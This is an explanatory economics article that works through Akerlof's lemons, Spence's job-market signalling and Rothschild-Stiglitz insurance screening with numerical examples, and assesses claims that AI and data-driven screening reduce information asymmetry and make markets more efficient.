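# Does machine screening reduce information asymmetry and make markets more efficient?

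## What are adverse selection, signalling and screening?

Information asymmetry exists when one party to a deal knows something relevant to its value that the other does not. The owner of a used car knows how well it runs, and a driver knows whether their car is parked on the street overnight, but the buyer or insurer has to set terms without that information. Most economists gave the problem little attention until the 1970s, when George Akerlof, Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz showed that it can shrink or destroy a market, and that the ways people find around it have drawbacks of their own. They shared the 2001 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences for this work. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' scientific background to the award, restates their models in a common notation.

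A newer argument about machine learning starts from the same economic models. If a statistical model can estimate from data what the other side used to keep private, much of the problem should go away. Marwala and Hurwitz (2015) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Asymmetric Information Theory* that as artificial intelligence reduces the asymmetry, markets become more efficient and people trade less. Whether any of this follows depends on what goes wrong in each economic model.

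All three models concern hidden characteristics, such as the quality of a car or the ability of a worker. Hidden behaviour, such as how carefully people drive once they have insurance, is a separate problem called moral hazard.

### Akerlof's used cars

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars as its example because they are easy to picture ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car). In a version rescaled to dollars, owners know what their own cars are worth to them, and these values are spread evenly from $0 to $10,000. Each car is worth 50% more to any buyer than to its owner, so a car worth $4,000 to its owner is worth $6,000 to a buyer.

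Every car should therefore be sold. Selling the $4,000 car creates a gain of $2,000, which economists call surplus. For a whole market, surplus is the total gains from trade: the goods' value to buyers minus their value to sellers, net of real costs such as the cost of proving quality. The price only determines how buyers and sellers divide the surplus. The average car here is worth $5,000 to its owner and $7,500 to a buyer, so a working market would create an average surplus of $2,500 per car.

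If buyers could see quality, each car would sell for a price between its value to its owner and its value to a buyer, which for the $4,000 car means between $4,000 and $6,000. Buyers cannot see quality, so all cars sell at one price, and a buyer has to work out which cars owners will sell at that price. At $10,000 every owner sells, but the average car is worth only $7,500 to a buyer, so buyers overpay by $2,500 on average. If buyers cut their offer to $7,500, owners who value their cars at more than that keep them, and the average quality of the cars on offer falls.

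| Price offered | Share of owners who sell | Average value to those owners | Average value to a buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 100% | $5,000 | $7,500 |
| $7,500 | 75% | $3,750 | $5,625 |
| $5,625 | 56% | $2,813 | $4,219 |
| $4,219 | 42% | $2,109 | $3,164 |

Each price cut removes the best of the remaining cars, and the price keeps falling toward zero. At any price *p*, the cars for sale are those worth between nothing and *p* to their owners. Their average value to the owners is *p*/2, which makes them worth three-quarters of *p* to a buyer. Since this is less than the price, nobody buys at any positive price, and the whole gain from trade of $2,500 per car is lost.

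Adverse selection occurs when the terms on offer attract mainly the sellers, borrowers or policyholders that the less informed side would rather avoid. Lowering the price, the usual remedy for a shortage of buyers, makes the problem worse.

The market collapses because one side knows more than the other, not because of ignorance alone. Akerlof compared it with a market in which both sides know equally little. An owner who cannot tell a good car from a bad one values it at the average, $5,000, while a buyer values it at $7,500, so every car sells. But Levin (2001), in *Information and the Market for Lemons*, showed that a wider gap in knowledge does not always reduce the gains from trade, because sellers' better information may change how much they supply as well as how much buyers will pay.

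The total collapse also depends on the values assumed. If buyers valued each car at twice what its owner does, the average car would be worth $10,000 to them, and every owner would sell at that price even though buyers couldn't tell the cars apart. *Adverse Selection*, a textbook chapter by Rasmusen (2005), works through an intermediate case in which cars are worth between $2,000 and $6,000 to their owners and 20 per cent more to buyers, who outnumber the sellers. The price settles at $3,000 and only the worst quarter of the cars is sold. Because the gain from selling a car is smallest for the worst cars, these sales yield only about 16 per cent of the available surplus.

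In another of Rasmusen's cases, buyers and owners put the same value on every car. That market also collapses, but nobody loses anything, because no trade would have created surplus. The number of missing sales is therefore a poor measure of the harm from adverse selection.

Akerlof used medical insurance for older Americans as a real example. When an insurer raises its premium, the people most certain they will need treatment keep buying, so the average health of its customers gets worse and the premium has to rise again. In a 1956 survey, 63 per cent of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, compared with 31 per cent of those over 65. These figures fit the theory but don't prove it, because the most common form of cover at the time was a group policy, which generally came with a job, and many older people no longer had one.

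Markets where quality varies widely still exist, which Akerlof attributed to institutions that counteract adverse selection, such as guarantees, brand names, restaurant chains along highways, and licences for doctors and barbers. Several of these work because a seller of bad goods would find them too expensive to imitate, an idea Spence developed into his theory of signalling.

### Spence's job market

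In signalling, the informed party reveals its type by taking an action that costs worse types more. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) used education as the action. Suppose some workers produce 1 and others produce 2. Employers cannot tell them apart when hiring, and pay each worker what they expect that worker to produce. Workers can acquire an amount of schooling *y*, which costs the less productive ones *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2, counting effort and time as well as money. To isolate the signal, Spence assumed that schooling does not make anyone more productive.

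Now let employers believe that anyone with at least some level *y*\* of schooling produces 2, and that everyone else produces 1. Schooling below *y*\* earns nothing extra and schooling above it earns nothing more, so each worker picks either zero or exactly *y*\*. The employers' belief turns out to be correct if two conditions hold:

- The less productive workers prefer a wage of 1 with no schooling to a wage of 2 with it, so 1 > 2 − *y*\*, which means *y*\* > 1.
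- The more productive workers prefer the wage of 2 even after paying for school, so 2 − *y*\*/2 > 1, which means *y*\* < 2.

Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly. This is a separating equilibrium, in which people's choices reveal their types and different types get different terms. In a pooling equilibrium, all types get the same terms.

The sorting uses up real resources. If the school requirement rises from 1.2 to 1.8, each productive worker spends 0.9 on school instead of 0.6 and keeps 1.1 instead of 1.4. Spence wrote that such increases "improve the quality of the sorting not one bit".

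If half the workers are of each kind, a market without signalling would pay everyone 1.5. With signalling, the less productive get 1 and the more productive keep less than 1.5 after the cost of schooling, so everybody is worse off. Average output is still 1.5 per worker, but schooling uses up between a sixth and a third of it. Even so, a productive worker can't gain by skipping school, because employers couldn't tell them from an unproductive one.

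Productive workers can gain from signalling when they are a minority. If three workers in four produce 1, the common wage without signalling is 1.25. A schooling requirement just above 1 leaves the productive workers with almost 1.5 after the cost of school, a gain of nearly 0.25 each, while each of the others loses 0.25. The average still falls from 1.25 per worker to about 1.125, because signalling shifts wages from the other workers to the productive ones and the money spent on school is lost.

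Spence also found pooling equilibria in the same market. If employers attach no meaning to schooling, nobody gets any. A schooling requirement can also survive even though everyone meets it and it conveys nothing. Suppose there are equal numbers of each kind of worker, and employers assume that anyone with less than 0.4 of schooling produces 1, and pay everyone else the average of 1.5. Both kinds then go to school, because 1.5 less the cost of schooling is more than a wage of 1. Since no applicant lacks the schooling, employers never see evidence against their assumption.

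The example leaves out the value of matching people to the right jobs. Spence accepted this objection, but replied that a signal's efficiency depends on the realistic alternatives for sorting people, which now include prediction from data. Real schooling also teaches things, but signalling seems to matter in practice too. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cited two studies in which American data on high-school enrolment and dropping out fitted a signalling model but not one in which education only builds skills.

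### Rothschild and Stiglitz's insurance menu

In screening, the less informed side moves first to learn the other side's type. The classic method is to offer a menu of contracts from which each type picks a different one. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, asked what such a menu looks like when insurers compete and only customers know their own risk.

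This example takes its amounts and theft risks from Rasmusen's version, where thefts are common enough to keep the arithmetic simple. Each customer owns a $12,000 car and nothing else. A safe customer has a 50 per cent chance of losing it to a thief, and an unsafe customer has a 75 per cent chance. Competition pushes premiums down to the expected payout. Suppose also that 60 per cent of customers are unsafe, and that satisfaction rises with the square root of wealth, a standard way to represent a dislike of risk.

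Insurers who knew each customer's type would sell everyone full cover. A safe customer would pay $6,000 and have $6,000 left whatever happened, and an unsafe one would pay $9,000 and have $3,000 left. Insurers who don't know the types can't offer both policies, because unsafe customers would buy the $6,000 policy and cost $9,000 each in claims.

Charging everyone the same fails as well. The average risk is 65 per cent, so an insurer that fully covers everyone breaks even at a premium of $7,800. A rival can then offer $8,000 of cover for $5,000. Safe customers switch, but unsafe customers stay because they are likely to need the other $4,000 of cover. The rival earns an average of $1,000 per policy, while the original insurer is left with customers who pay $7,800 and cost $9,000 on average. Rothschild and Stiglitz proved that, for any pooling arrangement in their model, some contract of this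 kind can draw the safe customers away.

A pair of contracts that separates the two groups can survive. Unsafe customers buy full cover for $9,000. Safe customers pay a rate that matches their own risk, 50 cents per dollar of cover, but insurers sell them only a limited amount. The limit has to be low enough that unsafe customers would not pretend to be safe. In this example, that means about $3,025 of cover, roughly a quarter of the loss, for a premium of about $1,513.

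The distortion is that safe customers get only partial cover. A safe customer ends up with $10,487 if the car isn't stolen and $1,513 if it is, a gamble the customer values the same as a certain $4,990 or so. Full cover at a fair price would have left $6,000. Going without insurance is worth a certain $3,000, so the limit on cover destroys about a third of the gain that insurance could bring. No one else gains from this, since unsafe customers get what they would have had if no safe customers existed, and insurers break even. Rothschild and Stiglitz observed that if unsafe customers admitted they were unsafe, safe customers would be better off and no one would be worse off.

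In this model, no set of contracts lasts if only one customer in ten is unsafe. Full cover for everyone then costs $6,300 and leaves each customer with a certain $5,700, which both types prefer to the separating pair. An insurer offering this single policy can therefore draw customers away from the separating pair, but a rival can then draw away the safe customers. Rothschild and Stiglitz found no simple intuition for this lack of equilibrium, and other theorists responded by changing the definition of equilibrium.

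Insurance policies that let customers choose their deductible, the part of a loss they pay themselves, closely resemble the menu in the model, but early tests on car insurance gave conflicting results. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, one study of a single insurer found support for both adverse selection and signalling, while another found no sign that riskier drivers chose better cover. The Academy said such tests are hard because adverse selection and moral hazard look alike in the data, and because screening and signalling remove part of the effect that researchers are looking for.

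Signalling and this kind of screening are closely related. Stiglitz (2000), in *The Contributions of the Economics of Information to Twentieth Century Economics*, noted that some theorists distinguish them only by who moves first, the informed side in signalling and the uninformed side in screening. The separating pair of insurance policies corresponds to the Spence equilibrium with the lowest schooling requirement that still deters less productive workers. In both cases the better types reveal themselves by accepting a burden, either the costs of schooling or risk they would rather not bear.

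### Two meanings of market efficiency

The surplus lost in these models is a failure of allocative efficiency. A market is allocatively efficient when all trades that create surplus happen and no others do. In finance, "market efficiency" usually means price informativeness instead, which is how well asset prices predict the value of what is traded. A market can be allocatively efficient without having informative prices, and vice versa.

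If the owners in the used-car example know no more than buyers, every car sells, say at $6,000, and the allocation is perfect, although the price carries no information about whether a particular car is any good. The price can also be accurate while the allocation is poor, as when only owners know which cars are good. If half the cars are worth $2,000 to their owners and half $6,000, and buyers value either kind at 20 per cent more, the average car is worth $4,800 to a buyer. That is too little to tempt the owner of a good car, so only the bad ones sell, for $2,400 if buyers are plentiful. That price is exactly what the traded cars are worth to their buyers, but half the cars stay with owners who value them less than buyers do, a loss of $1,200 per car.

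Better information can also change prices without putting resources to better use. Stiglitz credited the economist Jack Hirshleifer with the insight that some of the return to learning a fact before others do is pure rent. The trader who hears the news first profits at the expense of whoever sold too early. Prices also cannot be perfectly informative where information costs money. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' summary of a 1980 paper by Sanford Grossman and Stiglitz, nobody would have a reason to gather information if prices already reflected all of it.

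The debate about machines often confuses the two meanings of efficiency. Marwala and Hurwitz started from examples such as an employer assessing an applicant. They introduced efficiency through the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that market prices incorporate all information so that nobody can beat the market, and concluded that artificial intelligence makes markets in general more efficient. But a labour market has no share price. Evidence that trading algorithms make stock prices more accurate would therefore be of little use in judging whether the right people get hired, and vice versa.

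### Predicting a type instead of inducing people to reveal it

According to Stiglitz, research on hidden characteristics split early into two strands. One studied self-selection, in which people reveal themselves by what they choose, such as how much schooling to get in Spence's model or which policy to take from an insurance menu. The other studied direct spending on information, through tests, verification and search. Machine screening belongs to the second strand, because it uses a statistical model to predict a person's or product's hidden quality from data instead of inducing the informed party to reveal it. Marwala and Hurwitz drew the same contrast when they wrote that inducing the other party to reveal information is "no longer as necessary", because one can build a profile of that party from the internet.

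Using the word "screening" for both activities causes confusion, and older papers add to it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences noted that a 1975 article by Stiglitz used the word for what economists now call signalling.

An insurer that offers a menu of policies needs no data about individual customers. It can trust their choices because a customer who pretended to be a different type would lose more than they gained, but this requires safe customers to go without some cover. With a predictive model, they need not give up that cover. If the model could identify the safe car owners in the theft example without error, an insurer could sell them full cover for $6,000 and the distortion would vanish, though unsafe owners could not hope for a better deal than $9,000. Real models make errors, and their accuracy depends on a past correlation between records and outcomes that no incentive keeps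 in place.

A menu distorts the contract of every safe customer who signs up, whereas the cost of gathering information is closer to fixed, as Stiglitz observed of information generally. Gathering information therefore favours firms that can spread the cost over many deals. Self-selection also works only if people of different types choose differently, which normally requires them to have some idea of their own type, whereas a model can estimate a risk that the customer has never thought about.

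Adverse selection and screening predate computers. Akerlof described village moneylenders in India who charged 15, 25 or 50 per cent when the big city banks charged 6 to 10. An outsider who tried to profit from this gap would have attracted the worst borrowers and lost money. The moneylender could lend safely because he knew his neighbours, and he could keep his rates high because no competing lender knew them. A credit model replaces this personal knowledge with records, which a distant bank can also use.

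Akerlof described a harsher form of prediction in hiring, in which an employer with no better information may turn away members of a minority, even without prejudice, because race serves as an easily observed statistic for the quality of their schooling. When employers judge people by a group average, the reward for good training goes mostly to the group, so each member has less reason to train. Spence distinguished signals, which people can alter by spending money or effort, from "indices" such as race, sex or age, which they cannot. A predictive model can use both, but people can act only on the signals.

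In practice firms combine the two approaches, and theorists have begun to model the combination. Kurlat and Scheuer (2017), in *Signaling to Experts*, adapted Spence's job-market model by giving firms direct but imperfect information about workers, with some firms better informed than others. Li and Shimer (2025), in *Screening with Price and Data*, studied a lender who posts loan terms, receives applications, and then checks a noisy signal of each applicant's type before deciding whether to lend. Depending on conditions, borrowers may sort themselves by the terms they apply for, in which case screening happens through price alone. They may instead all apply for the same terms, with the lender using the data to reject some of them, or there may be no lending.

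## Who claims that machines reduce information asymmetry, and on what grounds?

The claim comes in three main versions. Marwala and Hurwitz imagine a market in which machines do both the buying and the selling. Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok, economists at George Mason University, wrote in the online magazine Cato Unbound (2015) that sensors, records and ratings now give buyers and sellers much the same facts. Spence (2021), in *A Reverse Adverse Selection Effect Enabled by Big Data*, expects algorithms to distinguish between people whom markets have so far treated alike.

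### Two machines with the same data

Marwala and Hurwitz make the boldest claim. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Theories* (2017), an overview of their book, they trace the fall in asymmetry, and the efficiency they expect from it, to easier screening through artificial intelligence and data mining. Their 2015 paper gives the reasoning behind the efficiency claim:

1. People decide badly because they have limited information and judge inconsistently. In a thought experiment, someone ranks 20 paintings by value and often ranks them quite differently ten days later.
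2. Machines can analyse far more data, estimate missing entries and infer facts that people would not easily find.
3. If machines replace the people on both sides of a deal, each can find similar information online, especially if the two are equally capable.
4. Both sides then know the same things, and the asymmetry falls almost to nothing.
5. Better and more equal information makes decisions more rational, so the market becomes more efficient.

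The argument works only if both machines have access to the facts that matter. Akerlof's car owner knows about the car from driving it, and could tell the software selling it about a failing gearbox. The buyer's software might find no trace of the problem online, however well it searches public data.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) describes simulated markets in which language models played both the expert sellers and their customers. The sellers still had private knowledge, because it came with their role in the market. The models were not reliably rational. In one condition with self-interested agents, customers kept approaching sellers even though doing so earned them less on average than staying out of the market would have.

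Marwala and Hurwitz expect online profiles to replace self-disclosure, and only one side needs a machine for this. They suggest that such a profile can be more accurate than anything the person could disclose, since people forget things and may be unable to reveal everything. But if the profile is better than the person's own knowledge, the asymmetry is reversed, and the side with the profile knows more.

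The 2015 paper contains no formal model, simulation or data, and Marwala and Hurwitz wrote that they "surmised" and "postulated" its conclusions. They used stronger language in *Information asymmetry*, a 12-page chapter of their 2017 book *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Theory*. According to the chapter's abstract, simulated results "demonstrate" that artificial agents reduce asymmetry, and trade falls as the number of these agents grows. The abstract does not describe the simulated market or give any figures. The design matters because if a programmer gives every simulated machine the same data, symmetry is an assumption of the simulation rather than a finding. A real test would give the agents different private information and check whether they could discover each other's.

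Marwala has since become more cautious. *AI Makes It Hard to Hide and Harder to Stay Safe* (2026), an article for United Nations University, argues that artificial intelligence can narrow some information gaps by making checks cheaper and more continuous. Software could compare a used car's service history, insurance records and sensor readings, and detect inconsistencies that a human inspector might miss. Marwala adds that the data may be incomplete, biased, manipulated or wrong. *The Market Can No Longer Govern Itself* (2026) treats the similarity between machines, which the 2015 argument relied on, as a danger, because financial firms using similar systems trained on similar data may all sell at once in a crisis.

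### Records, sensors and ratings

Cowen and Tabarrok's version of the claim requires much less capable technology. They wrote that buyers and sellers very often have "roughly equal knowledge", mainly because reliable records have become cheap to collect and share.

Their leading example is the used car. Mileage is the most important fact about a used car's value. Almost all cars had odometers by 1925, but sellers could wind them back. In 1972 the United States made tampering a federal felony. A 1986 law then required sellers to record the mileage on the title whenever a car changed hands, so a seller could no longer wind the odometer back past the last recorded figure. Services such as CarFax now collect these readings and sell them with repair and accident reports for a small fee. Most new cars also carry a device that records speed and braking, which could let careful owners prove how they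 had driven.

In this example, much of the reduction in information asymmetry came from regulation. The odometer had existed for decades before the law made its readings hard to fake, and no one had to predict anything from data.

Much of the other evidence in the essay concerns moral hazard, or hidden behaviour, and does little to show whether buyers can recognise hidden quality. Cowen and Tabarrok cite a field experiment in India in which teachers had to photograph themselves with their students at the start and end of each day. Absences fell by more than half. They also describe Snapshot, a device from the insurer Progressive that records when and how customers drive. It helps the insurer pick out safer drivers, but it also makes people drive more carefully, so a fall in claims would not show how much came from better selection.

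Monitoring can still reduce the need for screening. Cowen and Tabarrok expect employers who can measure performance cheaply to take more chances on applicants without impressive backgrounds, because they will find out quickly if a hire performs badly.

Ratings address both hidden quality and hidden behaviour. Uber passengers and drivers rate each other, which gives both an incentive to behave well and a record to consult. Cowen and Tabarrok's most striking case is Silk Road, an online market for illegal goods. Buyers had no legal remedy if a seller cheated them, yet ratings supported millions of dollars of trade.

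The essay also suggested using artificial intelligence to help sell information. The economist Kenneth Arrow had pointed out that buyers cannot judge what a piece of information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay. Cowen and Tabarrok proposed letting an artificial intelligence inspect the information and report only whether it was worth the price, then wiping its memory.

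Researchers have since developed this idea in two ways. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024) presents a simulated marketplace in which language models inspect information for buyers and retain only what they buy. Allowing inspection led to better outcomes, although the experiments uncovered biases that made the models act irrationally. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) is a theoretical study of an inventor who fears that an investor will steal an idea. If both delegate disclosure and payment to AI agents running on tamper-proof hardware, the inventor can safely reveal the whole idea, provided it isn't worth more than the hardware can protect. Above that value, partial disclosure still works better than none. These methods suit goods that software can examine in full, such as a document or a design, but they would not reveal a car fault that no sensor had recorded.

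Cowen and Tabarrok concluded that much American regulation addresses problems that peaked a generation or more ago, and that more rules should expire unless legislators renew them. The main responses came from the economists Joshua Gans and Jeff Ely. Gans argued in *It's Not the End of Regulation* (2015) that whoever does the monitoring can use the results selectively. Ely warned in *Let's Hope Not* (2015) that insurers might gain the advantage and that insurance might stop sharing risk.

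In their reply, *Symmetric Information Won't Be Perfect* (2015), Cowen and Tabarrok denied that they were predicting the end of regulation. They favoured rules that help people choose, such as making odometer readings from inspections easy to find online. They pointed out that symmetric information need not be perfect for markets to work, as in Akerlof's case of equally ignorant buyers and sellers. They accepted that people manipulate reviews, but described progress as "3 steps forward and 1 step back". That ratio was a judgement, which they supported by citing the continued use and high market value of companies such as Airbnb and Yelp.

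They had already conceded in the original essay that privacy would suffer. Permanent records make it harder for someone with a criminal conviction to start again, and people tend to overreact to some kinds of bad news. Even those with nothing to hide may become too cautious about what they write or do. Anyone who opts out loses some of the technology's benefits and goes back to the more expensive world of asymmetric information.

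One of these harms is also inefficient. An employer may lose little by rejecting every applicant with an arrest record, but if all employers do so, a large group of people may struggle to find work and some may reoffend. Each employer benefits from the information, while other people suffer most of the harm from the crime.

### Telling apart people whom the market treats alike

Spence gave the 2021 talk at an event held by Luohan Academy, a research institute set up by the Chinese technology company Alibaba. He began by explaining that pooling persists because signalling and screening may be unavailable, or may cost more than their users stand to gain. Suppose a self-taught bookkeeper could earn $500 more if employers recognised their skill, but the certificate that would prove it costs $800. The bookkeeper doesn't get the certificate, and employers offer the same pay to skilled and unskilled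 applicants. If an algorithm can find the skill in the bookkeeper's work history for a few dollars, employers can pay the bookkeeper more.

Spence called this a "reverse adverse selection effect". It only partly undoes pooling, because the algorithm estimates probabilities and will put some people in the wrong group. Spence's main evidence was the growth of big-data lending in China, which had reached people previously shut out of credit. Spence forecast a similar effect in labour markets, where detailed work histories might reveal specific skills or an ability to learn them quickly.

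He also expected people to change their behaviour, mostly for the better, once algorithms started judging them. To do so, they have to know what the algorithm rewards, so its transparency matters.

According to Spence, pooling tends to occur at the lower end of a market, so the people algorithms pick out there may be those who most need the opportunity. Others in the same pool may get worse terms than before. Spence warned that separating equilibria are not always better and that economists had not explored their distributional effects very thoroughly. In his example of health insurance, with enough genetic and behavioural data, people might be able to insure against everything except the risks that particularly affect them. Cowen and Tabarrok had similarly conceded that if everyone can verify that a patient has a cancer that costs $200,000 to treat, insurance for that patient will cost about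 $200,000.

Newer work has extended the claim to generative AI. Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Generative AI and Information Asymmetry*, modelled how AI-generated signals could help an employer or other principal judge people's hidden characteristics and monitor their work. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity* (2025), expect AI agents acting for consumers to cut transaction costs dramatically. That would bring the all-machine market closer, but lower transaction costs do not by themselves reveal what the other side knows.

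The Australian politician Andrew Leigh argues almost the opposite. In a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026), he said that AI also weakens many of the signals economists rely on, such as credentials as evidence of skill and output as evidence of effort. Applicants can get help writing their applications from the same tool an employer uses to assess those applications.

### What each part of the claim requires

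If these arguments are right, machines should reduce asymmetry, distortion, adverse selection and, in Marwala and Hurwitz's version, trade. Each prediction needs its own evidence, because one can be true while another is false.

More data reduces information asymmetry only if the less informed side learns more from it than the better informed side does. In the used-car market, asymmetry remains if the owner's private knowledge still helps predict a car's quality after the buyer has seen the model's estimate. For asymmetry to fall, the better informed side must also not respond by hiding more. In lecture slides published by Columbia Business School, Stiglitz noted that earlier models took asymmetries as given, whereas firms may have incentives to create them to increase their market power. The side that knew less can also end up knowing more. Cowen and Tabarrok wrote that the delivery company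 UPS knows more about its drivers' actions than the drivers do, which makes information cheaper for UPS without making it symmetric.

Distortion falls only if firms stop using the costly methods that prediction could replace. An employer who scores applicants with a model but still requires a degree doesn't save them the cost of getting one. Similarly, safe insurance customers benefit only if the insurer uses its better estimate to offer them fuller cover. The savings must also outweigh the added expense and effort, including data collection and anything people do to look good to the algorithm.

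Adverse selection declines if the model captures what leads people to accept or reject an offer. A model might explain most of the variation in car prices from age and mileage, but if only the owners know which gearboxes are failing, buyers will still find too many failing gearboxes among cars of the same age and mileage. The firm must also be free to act on what it learns. If the law makes an insurer charge everyone the same premium for the same policy, knowing which customers are riskier will not change who wants to buy it.

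Adverse selection could be low today without machines having reduced it. Cowen and Tabarrok cited a 1999 study by Cawley and Philipson, which found that life insurance cost less per unit of cover on larger policies. Adverse selection should make larger policies cost more per unit, because riskier customers want more cover. But the study predates most of the technology in Cowen and Tabarrok's essay, so it suggests that adverse selection was already low in life insurance.

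Marwala and Hurwitz expected fewer trades if information asymmetry disappeared. That would follow only if enough trade depends on the two sides having different information. People also trade because they have different tastes or uses for a good, and better information doesn't remove those reasons. In Akerlof's market, asymmetry prevents sales, so removing it would increase trade. Cowen and Tabarrok therefore took the large number of used-car sales as a sign that the asymmetry had mostly disappeared.

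## What do the classic models predict when screening becomes cheap?

One way to assess these claims is to add a cheap statistical test to each of the three classic models. In the used-car market, even a crude test restores most of the lost surplus. In the job market, a test can leave the average worker poorer. In insurance, a test can help some customers, and whether it does so by harming others depends on how the market worked before.

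### A test for used cars

In the used-car example, cars are worth between $0 and $10,000 to their owners and 50 per cent more to buyers, yet nothing sells. Now suppose a free test shows everyone whether a car is in the better half, worth more than $5,000 to its owner, or in the worse half, but shows nothing else about it.

Every owner in the better half will sell at $10,000. The average car in that half is worth $7,500 to its owner and $11,250 to a buyer, so buyers will pay $10,000 and all these cars sell. The worse half is the original market at half the scale, so it still collapses. The possible surplus averages $3,750 per car in the better half and $1,250 in the worse half. A single yes-or-no label therefore recovers 75 per cent of the possible surplus, although only half the cars change hands.

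The better half trades because its cars are similar enough in value. In any band of cars worth between *a* and *b* to their owners, the owner of the best car wants at least *b*, and the average car is worth 1.5 × (*a* + *b*)/2 to a buyer. All the cars can sell if 0.75(*a* + *b*) ≥ *b*, which simplifies to *b* ≤ 3*a*, meaning the top value is at most three times the bottom value. In a wider band, only the cars worth up to 3*a* sell.

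The best single dividing line is thus at $3,333, which recovers 89 per cent of the surplus. A second line at $1,111 raises this to 99 per cent. Trade in the lowest band always collapses because the band starts at zero, but that band contains very little surplus. Finer distinctions would therefore add almost nothing in this market.

Owners would take an exact test voluntarily, even if they had to pay a little for it. Stiglitz (1975) explained why in *The Theory of "Screening," Education, and the Distribution of Income*, using workers as his example. The best worker gets certified, which lowers what employers expect of everyone else. The best of the remaining workers then has a reason to get certified too, and so on down to the worst, whom employers can identify by elimination. Stiglitz called this the "Walras Law of screening information". As in Akerlof's collapse, the best leave the pool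 first, but they leave to trade as certified workers rather than to withdraw from the market.

If an exact test costs $100 and buyers compete for cars, owners will test any car they value at more than $200. Cars below that value account for less than 0.1% of the surplus. An untested car doesn't sell, so an owner's gain from testing is the surplus from the sale minus the cost of the test. Owners therefore test exactly the cars whose sale creates more surplus than the test costs.

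Who controls the test affects who gets the surplus. Akerlof noted that a merchant who can identify good cars and guarantee their quality may earn up to the full difference between the buyer's price and the seller's. If a car is worth $8,000 to its owner and $12,000 to a buyer, such a merchant could buy it for slightly more than $8,000 and resell it for almost $12,000. The car still goes to someone who values it more. *Lemonade from lemons* (Kartik and Zhong, 2026) studies a single seller who sets a price for a single buyer, under every possible distribution of information between them. It finds that some distributions let the buyer take the entire surplus, even though the seller sets the price.

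### How accurate the test has to be

Suppose the test mislabels a share *e* of the cars in each half. The pool labelled good then contains a share 1 − *e* of the better half and a share *e* of the worse half. Its average car is worth 7,500(1 − *e*) + 2,500*e* = 7,500 − 5,000*e* dollars to its owner and 11,250 − 7,500*e* dollars to a buyer. All the owners sell if the value to a buyer is at least $10,000, so the whole pool trades as long as *e* is no more than 1/6.

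With more errors, the owners of the best cars drop out. At a price *p* between $5,000 and $10,000, the pool supplies all its mislabelled cars and those correctly labelled cars that are worth up to *p*. Buyers will pay *p* only if the cars on offer are worth at least that much to them on average. Measuring money in thousands of dollars, this requires

1.5 × [12.5*e* + (1 − *e*)(*p*² − 25)/2] ≥ *p* × [5*e* + (1 − *e*)(*p* − 5)].

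The left side is the total value of the cars to buyers, and the right side is what buyers pay for them. Rearranging gives

(1 − *e*)*p*² − 20(1 − 2*e*)*p* + 75(1 − 2*e*) ≤ 0.

A price can satisfy this only if 400(1 − 2*e*)² ≥ 300(1 − *e*)(1 − 2*e*), which reduces to *e* ≤ 1/5. At exactly 1/5, the only workable price is $7,500. At higher error rates no price works, and the pool collapses completely, as it would with no test. The pool labelled bad does not trade at any error rate below one half, so the good cars in it stay unsold.

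| Share of cars mislabelled | Share of all cars sold | Share of possible surplus recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 75% |
| 10% | 50% | 70% |
| 16.7% | 50% | 67% |
| 18% | 45% | 56% |
| 20% | 30% | 30% |
| 21% | 0% | 0% |

A test that labels 83 per cent of cars correctly recovers two-thirds of the surplus, while one that labels 79 per cent correctly recovers none of it. The accuracy needed depends on how much more buyers value the cars than owners do. If cars were worth 60 per cent more to buyers, the whole good pool would trade with up to 25 per cent of cars mislabelled. If they were worth only 40 per cent more, the limit would be about 7 per cent. We therefore cannot tell from a screening tool's accuracy alone whether it will restore trade.

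A poor test can disrupt trade in markets where, unlike in Akerlof's, goods sell without one. Suppose cars are worth either $2,000 or $6,000 to their owners and 20 per cent more to buyers, and that 80 in every 100 are good. The average car is worth $6,240 to a buyer, which is more than the $6,000 a good car is worth to its owner, so all the cars sell without a test, for a total surplus of $104,000 per 100 cars. Now suppose a public test certifies 40 of the good cars and cannot classify the other 60. The test misclassifies no car, but the uncertified group contains 40 good cars and 20 bad ones, worth an average of $5,600 to a buyer. That is less than the good cars in the group are worth to their owners, who withdraw them. Only the certified cars and the 20 bad ones sell, and the surplus falls to $56,000.

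Roberts (2015), in *The Effects of Buyer Information on Consumer and Total Welfare*, analysed this problem for any public signal that sorts goods into groups. Levin had shown that making private information public improves trade when demand slopes downward, but buyers in that model learned whether each good was above or below a quality threshold. Roberts allowed good and bad items to fall into the same group. Total surplus can then fall because fewer goods sell, or even when more sell, if the additional sales create less surplus than the ones they replace.

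More information thus does not always make a market more efficient. In Kartik and Zhong's model, the market achieves the full surplus if both sides know the good's value, and also if neither does. A test that leaves buyers partly informed can produce less surplus than either case.

### A test for job applicants

In Spence's job market model, some workers produce 1 and others 2, and the more productive ones prove it with schooling that costs them at least 0.5. An accurate test that costs less than this can prove the same thing. If it costs 0.3 and employers accept it in place of a diploma, productive workers keep 1.7 instead of at most 1.5. The others earn 1 either way, so nobody loses. Where the schooling requirement was 1.8, which cost productive workers 0.9, the test saves each of them 0.6.

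The outcome is different if the market starts without any sorting. Suppose 60 per cent of workers are productive and everyone earns the average, 1.6. Productive workers won't go to school to set themselves apart, because even the cheapest schooling that would do so leaves them with only 1.5. A test costing 0.3 leaves them with 1.7, so they take it. Employers then know that anyone without a test result is less productive, and pay them 1.

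Output is still 1.6 per worker, but the tests cost an average of 0.18 per worker, so average net income falls to 1.42. Each productive worker gains 0.1, and each of the others loses 0.6.

Stiglitz used a model of this kind to show that the private return to screening can exceed the social return. Once the other productive workers have taken the test, a productive worker who skips it earns 1, while one who spends 0.3 to take it earns 2. The return to society is zero even before subtracting the cost of the test, because the test changes what people earn but not what they produce. Unlike the car owners, these workers gain mainly because they no longer subsidize their less productive colleagues.

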